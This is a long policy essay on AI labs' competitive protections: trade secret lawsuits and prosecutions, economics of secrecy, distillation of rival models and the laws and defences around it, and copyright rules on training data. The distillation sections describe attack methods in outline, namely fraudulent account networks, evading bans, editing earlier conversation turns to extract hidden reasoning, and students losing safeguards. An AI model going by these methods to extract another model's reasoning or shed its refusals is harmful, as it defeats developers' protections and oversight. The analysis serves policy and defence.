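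Lin reasoned that employers routinely ask candidates about their work, and that asking doesn't by itself encourage anyone to reveal secrets. She also found no facts showing that the interviewers should have known they were hearing secrets. She said Li might have used the slides only as notes, and "confidential" might have referred to his agreement with OpenAI to keep the recruitment private. She contrasted this with a case in which a document carried Genentech's name and the words "Internal Only". A laboratory that labels its documents that clearly would have a better chance with such a claim.

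Lin held that even if the interviewers had known, passively hearing a secret isn't the same as acquiring it, because acquisition takes an active step. OpenAI would still have broken the law if it had knowingly used what it heard, but xAI had no evidence of use. Daily Journal's *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend* reports that xAI's lawyers had argued they couldn't get evidence that OpenAI encouraged the copying without access to OpenAI's internal records. A plaintiff normally gets that access only after its complaint survives a motion to dismiss.

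xAI's success against Li made this harder. Early in a separate case it won an order keeping him out of OpenAI until it had confirmed the deletion of its files, and OpenAI withdrew his job offer. Since he never started, xAI could not argue that he had put its secrets to work there.

Use of the trade secrets would also have been difficult to prove at trial. Beck Reed Riden describes a 2019 case in which the self-driving car company WeRide persuaded a court to act against a start-up founded by its former chief executive. The start-up had demonstrated advanced driving only ten weeks after another WeRide employee left, which WeRide's expert said was impossible without WeRide's code. The start-up had also put its radar in the same unusual place on the roof as WeRide. AI laboratories release new capabilities often, so a sudden improvement is much weaker evidence of theft, and a stolen training method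 may leave no evidence as visible as the position of a radar.

### Two criminal cases

Prosecutors have an advantage over companies in investigating trade secret theft because they can search homes and seize computers. Their best-known AI case concerns Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal account, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The indictment said he pasted the text into a notes program and saved it as PDF files, which helped him avoid immediate detection. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* reports that the government identified 105 of the documents as trade secrets about the chips and systems on which Google trains its models.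 Ding meanwhile told investors in China that his start-up could reproduce Google's supercomputing technology.

In January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google engineer of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. An economic espionage conviction requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. In August the judge threw out the seven espionage convictions because he found too little evidence of this (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" but upheld the theft convictions (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*).

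On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, according to *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026). Each theft count carried a maximum of ten years. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Ding's company and on a Chinese start-up investor and its funds. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

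The case took two and a half years from arrest to sentencing, and in that time AI developers released several generations of models. Punishment may deter other thieves, but it comes too late to protect the lead that a stolen training method gave its developer. Chip designs probably stay valuable for longer, because a rival needs years to build on them.

In the second case, OpenAI staff found a recording device behind a television in an executive conference room on 30 September 2026. The FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, on 9 October. OpenAI fired him and said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026).

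*Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Alfozan has pleaded not guilty and that his trial will begin on 20 January 2027. He faces one charge of intercepting private conversations, which carries a maximum of five years in prison. Prosecutors haven't charged him with espionage or trade secret theft. On 24 November a judge allowed his release on a $1 million bond. His lawyer had argued that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets, and prosecutors replied that their investigation might not be over (*Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room*, Bot Mutiny, 2026).

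The charge shows how other laws can fill gaps in trade secret law. Prosecutors can convict someone of bugging a room without proving that anyone said anything valuable in it.

### What stronger secrecy does to innovation

US states have changed their trade secret laws at different times, so economists can compare states that changed their laws with states that didn't. Ivan Png (2017) scored each state's law on six features, such as how long a company has to sue, as states adopted the Uniform Trade Secrets Act. He found that stronger protection was associated with more research spending by large companies and by companies in high-technology industries.

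Andrea Contigiani, David Hsu and Iwan Barankay (2018) compared inventors in states whose courts adopted the inevitable disclosure doctrine with inventors elsewhere, before and after the change. The doctrine gives employers more power to stop staff from joining rivals. Innovation, as measured by patents, fell where courts adopted it, though part of the fall may have come from companies keeping inventions secret instead of patenting them. The researchers found no support for the idea that innovation fell because fewer job moves meant fewer new combinations of ideas. Their results fit better with inventors making less effort to impress other employers once those employers could no longer easily hire them.

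Both findings can be true, because a company can spend more on research and get less from it. Matthew Johnson, Michael Lipsitz and Alison Pei found both effects when they studied every change in how strictly US states enforced non-competes from 1991 to 2014. Public companies invested more after enforcement became stricter, but an average-sized increase in strictness led to 16% to 19% less patenting over the following ten years. People also changed jobs less often and started fewer companies in innovative industries. This suggests that the spread of knowledge between companies was worth more than the extra investment.

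Patents are a poor measure of progress in AI because several leading developers file hardly any. But the loss came about through fewer staff moves and fewer new firms, and both effects seem likely in AI too. If California began enforcing non-competes, AI progress there would probably slow, and the leading companies would face fewer new challengers.

Daniel Gross studied a more extreme form of secrecy, in which the US government ordered the inventors behind more than 11,000 patent applications to keep their inventions secret during the Second World War. It lifted nearly all the orders when the war ended. The orders seem to have kept sensitive technology out of public view, but they also reduced and delayed later inventions that built on the hidden ones. Affected companies shifted their patenting to other fields until at least 1960. The apparent success in hiding technology offers some encouragement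 for containing a dangerous technique, although the wartime government could punish inventors who talked, and few of them could have taken their work to a foreign competitor.

Deepak Hegde, Kyle Herkenhoff and Chenqi Zhu (2023) studied the opposite change, a 1999 law that made the US patent office publish most applications 18 months after filing instead of when it granted the patent. This brought disclosure forward by about two years. They compared US patents with European patents on the same inventions, which the law didn't affect. The US patents received more citations, and received them sooner, and fewer companies appeared to duplicate each other's work. Companies in fields where patents had previously taken longest to appear also increased their research spending, by about 4% for each standard deviation of extra delay.

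Earlier publication therefore seems to have helped the people who read the patents without discouraging companies from investing. But those companies still had patents to protect what they disclosed, whereas an AI laboratory that publishes an unpatented method gives up secrecy, its only protection.

### How long a method stays exclusive

In 1985 the economist Edwin Mansfield reported, from a survey of 100 US companies, that rivals generally knew the details of a new product or process within about a year. Some AI methods have spread faster. On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to work through problems at length before answering, and explained little about its training. About four months later, on 20 January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek published a model with similar abilities and a paper on how to train one.

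OpenAI had the basic idea much earlier, though. Reuters reported on the project, then called Q*, in November 2023, at least 14 months before DeepSeek's paper. The period before a product appears may account for most of a laboratory's advantage, and outsiders can rarely measure that period.

Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. Capability also depends on chips and data, so this gap is only a rough guide to how long methods stay secret.

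Independent discovery limits what secrecy law can add. Suppose each of *n* rivals has a 5% chance each month of finding a method through its own research, and there is a 10% chance each month that a departing employee takes it to one of them. The average time until a first rival has it is

1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.95ⁿ) months.

If the law stopped every leak through staff, the 0.9 would become 1.

| Number of rivals | Exclusive period with staff leaks | Exclusive period without them |
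|---|---|---|
| One | 6.9 months | 20 months |
| Five | 3.3 months | 4.4 months |

A perfect secrecy law nearly triples the exclusive period when a laboratory has one rival, but adds about a month when it has five. The frontier looks more like the five-rival case for ideas that many researchers are already pursuing, and more like the one-rival case for an idea that almost nobody else would think of.

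### Longer leads or hidden progress

Laboratories publish much less about their best models than they once did. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, its sources of training data and the weight given to each source. Its 2023 report on GPT-4 withheld the model's size, data, hardware and training method, citing competition and safety. Google DeepMind holds back some papers for six months, about as long as rivals might need to find a method themselves. Companies scored an average of 40 out of 100 on the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, down from 58 a year earlier, although some of the questions had changed.

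Competition probably explains most of this secrecy, but trade secret law adds to it. A company that publishes a method permanently loses trade secret protection for it, so it has a legal reason not to publish even when the method would have stayed secret for only a few months.

On this evidence, trade secret law does more to hide progress than to extend a laboratory's lead, at least for methods. In California, people who know a method can move freely between employers, a former employer struggles to prove that a rival used it, and other laboratories may discover it independently. But no rival will independently produce the same billions of numbers that make up a model's weights, and copying them is clearly illegal and easier to trace. The law is therefore most useful for protecting weights, where the safety argument for secrecy is also strongest.

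Secrecy also hides less from close rivals than from others. A rival in San Francisco can hire an engineer who knows what another laboratory is working on, while a university or a small foreign developer usually can't afford to. Secrecy may therefore slow the spread of dangerous methods to the wider world more than it slows the close rivals who are racing each other.

A government that wanted leading laboratories to stay ahead for longer could achieve more by enforcing non-compete agreements than by strengthening trade secret law, because enforcement would keep know-how inside a laboratory without anyone having to prove theft. Enforcement would also give an engineer who thinks the laboratory is taking too many risks a strong reason to stay.

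## Training a rival model on another model's outputs

Trade secret law and non-compete agreements protect only what a laboratory keeps to itself, so they offer much less protection against distillation, in which a rival trains its model on answers the laboratory sells to its customers.

### How distillation works

Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean named distillation in 2015. They wanted to transfer the abilities of a large network, the teacher, to a smaller one, the student, that would be cheaper to run. An ordinary training label shows only that a picture is of a dog, but a teacher also gives a probability to every other answer, and these probabilities show that the dog looks more like a wolf than a car.

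The teacher gives each possible answer *i* a score *z*ᵢ. A formula turns the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*),

where *T* is a setting called the temperature. Suppose the scores are 6 for dog, 3 for wolf and 0 for car. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 95%, 4.7% and 0.2%, so the wrong answers barely register. At a temperature of 3 they are 67%, 24% and 9%, and the student gets much more information about how the three are related. Training then adjusts the student's weights to bring its own probabilities *q*ᵢ close to the teacher's, by minimising −Σ *p*ᵢ log *q*ᵢ.

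Hinton and colleagues tested this on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. A small student network made 146 errors after ordinary training and 74 when trained with the teacher's probabilities, while the teacher made 67. In another test, they removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they corrected its bias against answering 3, the student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s, because the teacher's probabilities for images of other digits carried information about what a 3 looks like.

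A company that distils a rival's model usually gets the model's text instead of the probabilities it assigned to each word. The company writes prompts that exercise the skill it wants, such as fixing faulty code, and sends them to the rival's model. It discards poor answers, such as code that fails its tests, and trains its own model to predict the rest word by word.

Reasoning traces, the steps a model writes out before it answers, make better training material than the answers alone. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes a test in which Anthropic used its Claude Opus 4.8 as the teacher. A student model trained on the full traces scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, while one trained on summaries of the traces scored 71.8%.

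The teacher can also grade several of the student's attempts at a problem, and reinforcement learning then makes answers like the best ones more likely, so the student learns from its own attempts instead of imitating the teacher's wording.

### What a student can and can't learn

In 2023 Arnav Gudibande, Eric Wallace and colleagues trained smaller models on ChatGPT's answers. These models imitated ChatGPT's style well enough to impress human raters, but they improved little on tasks that the training examples didn't cover. Using a better base model helped more than adding examples.

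Distillation works better when the student is already strong and the examples include reasoning. DeepSeek showed this in 2025 by using its reasoning model, R1, to teach a mid-sized Alibaba model. After training on about 800,000 examples, the student solved 72.6% of the problems in a US mathematics competition. The same model solved 47% when DeepSeek trained it with large-scale reinforcement learning instead.

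A distiller doesn't get the teacher's weights, training code or record of failed experiments, and it still needs a base model. If 16 million exchanges with a teacher averaged 2,000 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one), they would total 32 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained the base version of its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, more than 400 times as many.

A model trained on another model's outputs can pick up traits that no one meant to pass on. Alex Cloud and colleagues (2025) made a model prefer owls and had it write lists of numbers. Another copy of the same base model, trained on those numbers, also came to prefer owls. The effect disappeared when the second model came from a different base model, so a rival with its own base model probably wouldn't inherit hidden traits in this way.

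### Who has accused whom

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What it was after, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
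| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, tool use and control of a computer |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

MiniMax accounted for nearly 80% of the total and DeepSeek for about 1%. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected almost half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers that run networks of false accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with unrelated ones. Anthropic said it identified the companies with high confidence from internet addresses and request data, some of which matched individual staff. Outsiders can't check most of this evidence, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accused.

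Other American developers have made similar claims. Google reported an attack of 100,000 queries on its Gemini model, according to Lawfare. OpenAI told a congressional committee, in a statement quoted by Just Security, that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from OpenAI's models and used outside services to get round OpenAI's restrictions.

*America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that in late June Anthropic accused Alibaba of what it called the "largest known distillation attack". Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges through 25,000 fraudulent accounts over six weeks. Each account averaged about 27 exchanges a day, which a busy programmer could easily send, but the pattern across accounts looked suspicious.

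By then the US government had taken up the companies' complaint. In an April memo, Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, accused groups based mostly in China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" against American models (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)). On 22 July he said Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable to build Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Johnson (2026) reports in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* that Kratsios didn't explain how the government knew, and that Moonshot didn't answer a request for comment.

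In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI went further in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. They described distillation as the "critical core" of these companies' work on AI.

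Some details in the agencies' advisory are wrong. The agencies say DeepSeek used several American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but their list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after the original R1 and V3. DeepSeek could have used them for later versions, but not in the period the agencies give. The agencies' list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI published under a licence permitting this kind of use. These mistakes don't disprove the main accusation, but they are a reason not to rely on the advisory for which models were used to train which.

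DeepSeek denied part of the charge during the review of its 2025 *Nature* paper on R1, saying that R1 hadn't learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that its base model had learned from web pages, some of which contain AI-written text. Fudan University in Shanghai published a commentary arguing that the White House memo aims to keep access to AI aligned with American interests. Martindale (2026) reports in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that China's government threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models.

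American companies distil each other's models too. In his lawsuit against OpenAI, Elon Musk testified that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to at least some extent, and that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies". Musk was an interested witness, but his admission is more believable because it went against his own company.

### Which laws a distiller might break

Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, makes a detailed legal case against calling distillation theft. He first rules out copyright, because distillation doesn't copy the developer's code and a model's answers have no copyright unless a person contributed enough to them. Stephen Thaler lost his claim for his AI-made picture under this rule. OpenAI's terms also give customers whatever rights the company might have in the answers.

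Patent law is no more useful to the developer, because a rival can train on a model's answers without using the patented method that produced them. Sokhansanj notes that the leading developers haven't alleged patent infringement.

Trade secret law offers a better argument. Sokhansanj says a model's ordinary answers aren't secret, because anyone with an account can get them. The strongest reply is *Compulife v. Newman*. Compulife let the public look up life insurance quotes online, and its competitors had a hacker collect millions of them automatically. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in 2020 that the database could be a trade secret even though each quote was public. In 2024 it upheld a ruling that the competitors had misappropriated the secret.

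A developer could argue that its model is similar to the database in *Compulife*, because the pattern across millions of answers is not public even though each answer is. The federal trade secrets act also lists misrepresentation among the improper ways of obtaining a secret, and opening accounts under false names seems to qualify. Sokhansanj replies that *Compulife* involved a proprietary database and allegations of copied code. The competitors in that case also took the database's own records, whereas a rival that trains on a model's outputs gets newly written text and does not obtain the weights. Sokhansanj's argument seems stronger for ordinary answers.

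He is less convincing about hidden reasoning. In July he wrote that the case would be different if distillers could get full nonpublic reasoning, but that there was no evidence that they could. In September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an operation, active since early July, that had manipulated OpenAI's models to extract protected reasoning. A developer that hides its models' reasoning has taken precautions to keep it secret, and a test like Anthropic's shows that the secrecy has commercial value. A court would still have to decide whether reasoning that a model generates to answer one customer's question can be the developer's trade secret. Mondaq's *Understanding AI distillation in the trade secret context* describes the law on this as unsettled.

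Breach of contract is easier to prove, because developers' terms forbid this kind of training. But the developer has to find out who is behind a false account, prove its losses, and collect the money from a company in China, where courts have only occasionally enforced American judgments. Federal copyright law may also override the ban on such training, as it may the terms of a licence on weights. A distiller can also avoid the contract by buying records of other people's conversations with a model, a method Martindale describes as harder to stop than a direct attack.

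Computer fraud law is more promising when a distiller has evaded a block. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), which narrowed the main federal hacking statute, a police sergeant took money to look up a licence plate in a database he could use for his work. The Supreme Court held that he hadn't violated the statute, because he was entitled to enter that part of the system, even though his purpose was improper. A customer who distils a model through an ordinary account is in much the same position.

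A distiller that returns under a false name after the developer bans it is in a weaker legal position. Sokhansanj cites *United States v. Cuomo*, in which an appeals court upheld the convictions of people who used other people's details to access protected records on a public website. A prosecutor could argue that a banned distiller also bypassed a barrier, though the crime would be bypassing it rather than training on the outputs.

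In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, an article for War on the Rocks, Fedasiuk (2026) takes a harder line on China than Sokhansanj but agrees that distillation is a legitimate technique. He objects to the systematic use of deception to gain access, which he says is designed to steal trade secrets. He and Sokhansanj disagree more about what to call the conduct than about which part of it is wrong.

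### How much it contributes, and how much chips matter

Anthropic says Chinese developers' progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities they took from American models. Neither Anthropic nor the three agencies have published an estimate of how good the Chinese models would be without distillation.

Sokhansanj notes that, in Anthropic's disclosure, DeepSeek had far fewer exchanges with Claude than Moonshot or MiniMax, yet it makes some of China's most powerful models. But the number of exchanges may be a poor measure of their value. In 2025 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained a mid-sized model on 1,000 worked solutions from a Google model, which raised its score on a set of 30 competition problems from 8 to 15. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges could therefore have been very useful if they were well chosen.

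Anthropic's test with full and summarised reasoning is the most direct evidence from a current model. A student model trained on the exact traces scored nearly nine percentage points higher on one coding benchmark than one trained on summaries. The test doesn't show how much the student gained from distillation overall, or whether the gain would carry over to tasks unlike the benchmark.

Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* offers a different explanation for the pattern in the February disclosure. It argues that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax are independent companies that struggle to get good training data, and that distillation quickly fills the gap. If so, blocking distillation would push them to pay people to write examples or build more of their own tests, which would cost more but wouldn't stop them. The later accusation against Alibaba fits this explanation poorly,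 since Alibaba has a huge number of customers and plenty of data.

A company needs chips to train on the outputs it collects. Kratsios said Moonshot had also used servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, perhaps through Thailand. American hardware, as well as Claude, could therefore account for much of Kimi K3's performance. Anthropic argues that limits on chip exports also restrict distillation, because distillation at scale requires advanced chips. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* treats action against distillation as a way to make export controls more effective.

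The earlier formula for a leader and a follower, with the same starting numbers, gives a rough comparison. Suppose distillation accounts for two-fifths of the leakage, so stopping it would cut the leakage rate from 5% of the gap each month to 3%. Suppose also that tighter chip controls would slow the follower's own research from 70% of the leader's pace to 60%.

| Policy | Lead after one year | Lead in the long run |
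|---|---|---|
| No change | 6 months | 6 months |
| Distillation stops | 7.2 months | 10 months |
| Chip controls tighten | 6.9 months | 8 months |
| Both | 8.2 months | 13.3 months |

These rates are assumptions, and nobody knows the true ones. With different rates, chip controls could easily matter more than distillation. But in this example, even ending distillation completely adds only about five weeks to the lead in the first year. This fits Fedasiuk's view that stopping distillation attacks would slow China's progress but not stop it. He notes that Moonshot developed one of its notable abilities, coordinating a group of AI agents, on its own.

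### Technical defences and bills in Congress

Developers have so far relied mostly on technical defences. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported in October that new methods had cut the data that distillers collect by around 90% to 99%. The company stopped new customers from editing earlier parts of a conversation, which distillers had done to make a model reveal its reasoning. It also trained classifiers to detect extraction attempts and banned tens of thousands of accounts. The company says it gave up meaningful revenue by refusing to serve distillers.

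These figures measure what distillers collected, not how much worse their models became. Distillers may also switch to a less protected model, which is why Anthropic wants other companies to adopt similar defences. The classifiers wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of requests, but at 100 million legitimate requests a day, that could mean up to 100,000 mistakes a day.

OpenAI followed in November with *Combatting adversarial distillation*. In its internal tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra but only 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that customers need to see this reasoning because it is often the first sign that an automated process is going wrong. Hiding it to protect a developer's lead could therefore make customers less safe, since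 a faulty process may run on until it does damage.

The three agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers get, which would spoil their training data without alerting them. But an honest customer whom the developer wrongly suspected, such as a researcher who runs the same test thousands of times, would also get worse answers and might never find out.

In April, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would authorise sanctions and a public list of offenders. Critics quoted in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*, a Taiwanese news article (何, 2026), say the bill relies too heavily on breaches of developers' terms of service, so a company could change what counts as an offence by editing its own contract. They want an offence to require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction. They also want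 the bill to require a published summary of the evidence against anyone on the list, and to protect open-source work and safety research. The bill had apparently not become law by mid-November, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, urged the government to pass it.

In October, Representatives Pat Harrigan and George Whitesides announced a milder bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write voluntary standards against distillation by entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Johnson (2026) explains in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* that NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing that open models depend on. That definition could matter more than the voluntary standards, because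 later laws might adopt it.

By mid-October, the US government had not put any Chinese developer on its export blacklist, the Entity List, over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). The Senate's draft defence bill would bar the Pentagon from using certain Chinese models and any model substantially distilled from them. An American company that had distilled one of those Chinese models would then lose military customers, even if the Chinese developer had allowed the distillation.

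### The charge of inconsistency

American developers built their models largely from other people's writing, usually without permission. Gizmodo's *Trump admin accuses China of industrial scale theft of AI tech* suggested that their complaints about distillation were hypocritical. Klaassen (2026), in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, argues that the US government can't defend training on copyrighted text and also condemn Chinese companies for training on American models' outputs. About a week before the agencies' advisory, the Justice Department had told a court that training on copyrighted text is fair use, the US rule that permits some copying without permission.

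Defenders of the government's position can correctly point out that fraud distinguishes the worst distillation campaigns from ordinary web crawling. A crawler doesn't need to create thousands of fake customer accounts or return under a new name after a ban to read a public web page. But the fraud doesn't show that training on the outputs is wrong, and it wouldn't justify a rule against distillers who gave their real names. A developer that collected its own data from pirate sites or ignored a website's request not to crawl it also can't rely on this distinction.

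Developers can also argue that a distilled model competes directly with the model whose outputs it was trained on, whereas a language model doesn't replace a novel. Competition matters in copyright law, but publishers also complain that AI systems compete with them by answering questions their articles used to answer. On ownership alone, the developers' complaint is weaker, because publishers own a copyright in what the developers took, while developers have no clear right in their models' answers.

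The government could defend its position better on safety grounds. A distilled model may be able to find weaknesses in software or help with dangerous biology, while a model's effect on the market for novels poses no such danger. A government could consistently allow training on published text while restricting the transfer of dangerous abilities, but the restriction should then depend on which abilities are transferred and apply to American distillers as well. Sokhansanj reaches a similar position out of concern about competition, warning that power over AI will become more concentrated if developers may learn from everyone else but can stop others from learning from them.

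### What a ban would do

An effective ban on this kind of training would lengthen the leader's advantage, but rivals could still develop the same abilities themselves. In the racing models, such a ban is more like guarding weights than granting a broad patent, so it should do more to lengthen the lead than to increase the prize for winning. Whitesides argues for his bill on the grounds that each month gained is a month to build safeguards. That benefit depends on the developer using the time to build them, which neither bill would require.

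Distillation also gives developers a reason to hold back their best models, since rivals can only learn from a model they can query. MiniMax redirected its traffic to a new model in less than a day. If a ban or better defences reduced the risk of distillation, developers might release models sooner. Outsiders would then know more about how capable AI had become, but more people would also have access to the newest abilities.

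The ban's effect on competition depends on whom it reaches. Harrigan says rivals can distil a leading model for 5% to 10% of what its developer spent, or $25 million to $50 million for a $500 million model. Competition from these cheaper models could reduce the leader's revenue enough to discourage investment. But the leading developers have chips, customers and distribution, and they have continued to train larger models despite years of distillation.

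A legal ban would most affect American start-ups and universities, because US courts can easily reach them. A company in Beijing that already conceals its access by using resellers has less to fear. A strict ban could also catch developers who never queried a rival's model, because so much of the web now contains AI-written text. Kratsios himself calls legitimate distillation a "vital part" of open innovation. A broad ban would remove one of the cheaper ways for a small firm to compete.

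The main safety argument for a ban is that safeguards tend to be lost in distillation. A distiller collects successful answers and has little use for refusals, so the student model can learn to find flaws in software without learning when to refuse. It also lacks any filter that the original developer runs outside its model. Anthropic says companies have released distilled models without safeguards to match their abilities, and it accuses Zhipu (also called Z.AI) of distilling American models' cyber skills. If the student's weights are then published, nobody can recall them.

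A distiller can copy restrictions when it wants to, though. DeepSeek allegedly had Claude write harmless replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to teach its own models to avoid those subjects. A developer that does this for political topics could also train its model to refuse help with weapons, so weak safeguards are partly the distiller's choice. A ban on distillation also wouldn't stop anyone from training a dangerous model independently.

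Sokhansanj wants the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to test how much distillation improves dangerous abilities, and whether open-weight models already offer the same help. The centre could train two copies of one base model, one on a leading model's outputs and the other on the best freely available data, and compare what they can do and what they refuse. A large difference in dangerous abilities would justify much stronger measures than the current evidence does.

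## Copyright in training data and who can afford to train

Language models learn mostly from text that people wrote, and copyright covers much of it for decades. A developer has to copy a work at least once to train on it, and that copy infringes copyright unless the owner agrees or the law makes an exception. Countries disagree about how broad the exception should be. Their rules affect who can afford to train a model and how much developers disclose about their data.

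### Rules on training in seven places

| Place | Can a company train on published works without permission? |
|---|---|
| United States | Only if a court would call it fair use |
| European Union | Yes, with lawful access, unless the owner has opted out |
| Japan | Usually, unless it would unreasonably harm the owner |
| Singapore | Yes, with lawful access |
| United Kingdom | No, the exception covers only non-commercial research |
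| India | No clear exception |
| China | No clear exception |

US courts weigh four factors to decide fair use: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the defendant took, and the effect on the market for the original. They judge each case on its own facts, so a developer may spend $500 million on a model before learning whether the training was legal.

EU law has two exceptions that let people copy works for computational analysis, known as text and data mining. Under a 2019 directive, universities and other research organisations may mine works for scientific research, and owners can't opt out. Companies may mine for any purpose unless the owner has reserved the right, normally in a machine-readable notice. The EU's AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models, including those that publish their weights, to have a policy for respecting these opt-outs and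 to publish a summary of their training data. In the official template for the summary, large developers list the top 10% of the web domains they copied from, by volume, but not individual works.

Since 2019, Japan has allowed copying of copyrighted works when the purpose isn't to enjoy their expression. Under government guidance from 2024, this exception doesn't cover a developer that sets out to reproduce an artist's expression or copies a database that its owner sells for analysis. Singapore's 2021 Copyright Act overrides contract terms that forbid copying for data analysis, though a developer still can't bypass a paywall.

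In December 2024 the British government proposed an exception like the EU's. Musicians and writers campaigned against it, ministers stopped calling it their preferred option, and Parliament had not changed the law by spring 2026. In December 2025 a committee of India's commerce ministry suggested letting developers train on any work they had obtained lawfully. Owners would have no right to refuse, but developers would pay royalties once their models earned money.

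China's 2023 rules on generative AI require developers to use lawful sources and respect intellectual property. A Hangzhou court suggested in 2024 that training could be acceptable if the developer didn't aim to reproduce the original expression. On paper, then, a Chinese developer has less legal certainty than one in Japan or Singapore.

### Four American cases

Three authors sued Anthropic in 2024, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on their books was fair use, and that Anthropic had acted lawfully in scanning print books it had bought. But he also ruled that Anthropic had broken the law by saving more than 7 million pirated books in a "central library", as Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) reports. Anthropic settled the piracy claim for $1.5 billion, and another judge gave final approval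 on 20 July 2026. According to the official settlement website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement, the first round of payments was set for the week of 23 November and would cover about 70% of each award. Some authors and publishers opted out and are still suing.

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta* in Meta's favour, although Meta had also downloaded books from pirate sites. He stressed that the plaintiffs had produced too little evidence of harm and might have won with a better record. He thought the real danger was market dilution, in which a flood of AI-written books crowds out human authors. Sag (2026), in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*, points out that the dilution argument didn't decide the case and that the parties hadn't argued it. Book publishers have nevertheless based two new lawsuits on it, against Meta and Google, according to Albanese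 (2026), in *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief*.

The first appeals court to rule on AI training found against the developer. Three Toronto students founded the start-up Ross Intelligence, which built a search engine that answered lawyers' questions with passages from court opinions. Anyone may use the opinions. But to teach the system which passages fitted a question, Ross's contractors wrote about 25,000 practice memos, and they took many of the questions from headnotes, which are short summaries written by editors at Thomson Reuters' Westlaw service. On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit held in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* that copying 2,243 of these headnotes was not fair use (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026).

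Ross argued that its customers never saw a headnote. The court focused on the product, which did the same job as Westlaw, and called the use "minimally transformative, at best". Ross could have written its questions from ten million free opinions, but it used the headnotes because they were quicker. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes the court's answer: "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying." The ruling doesn't settle whether training a chatbot is fair use, because Ross's system wrote nothing new and was meant to replace the service it copied from.

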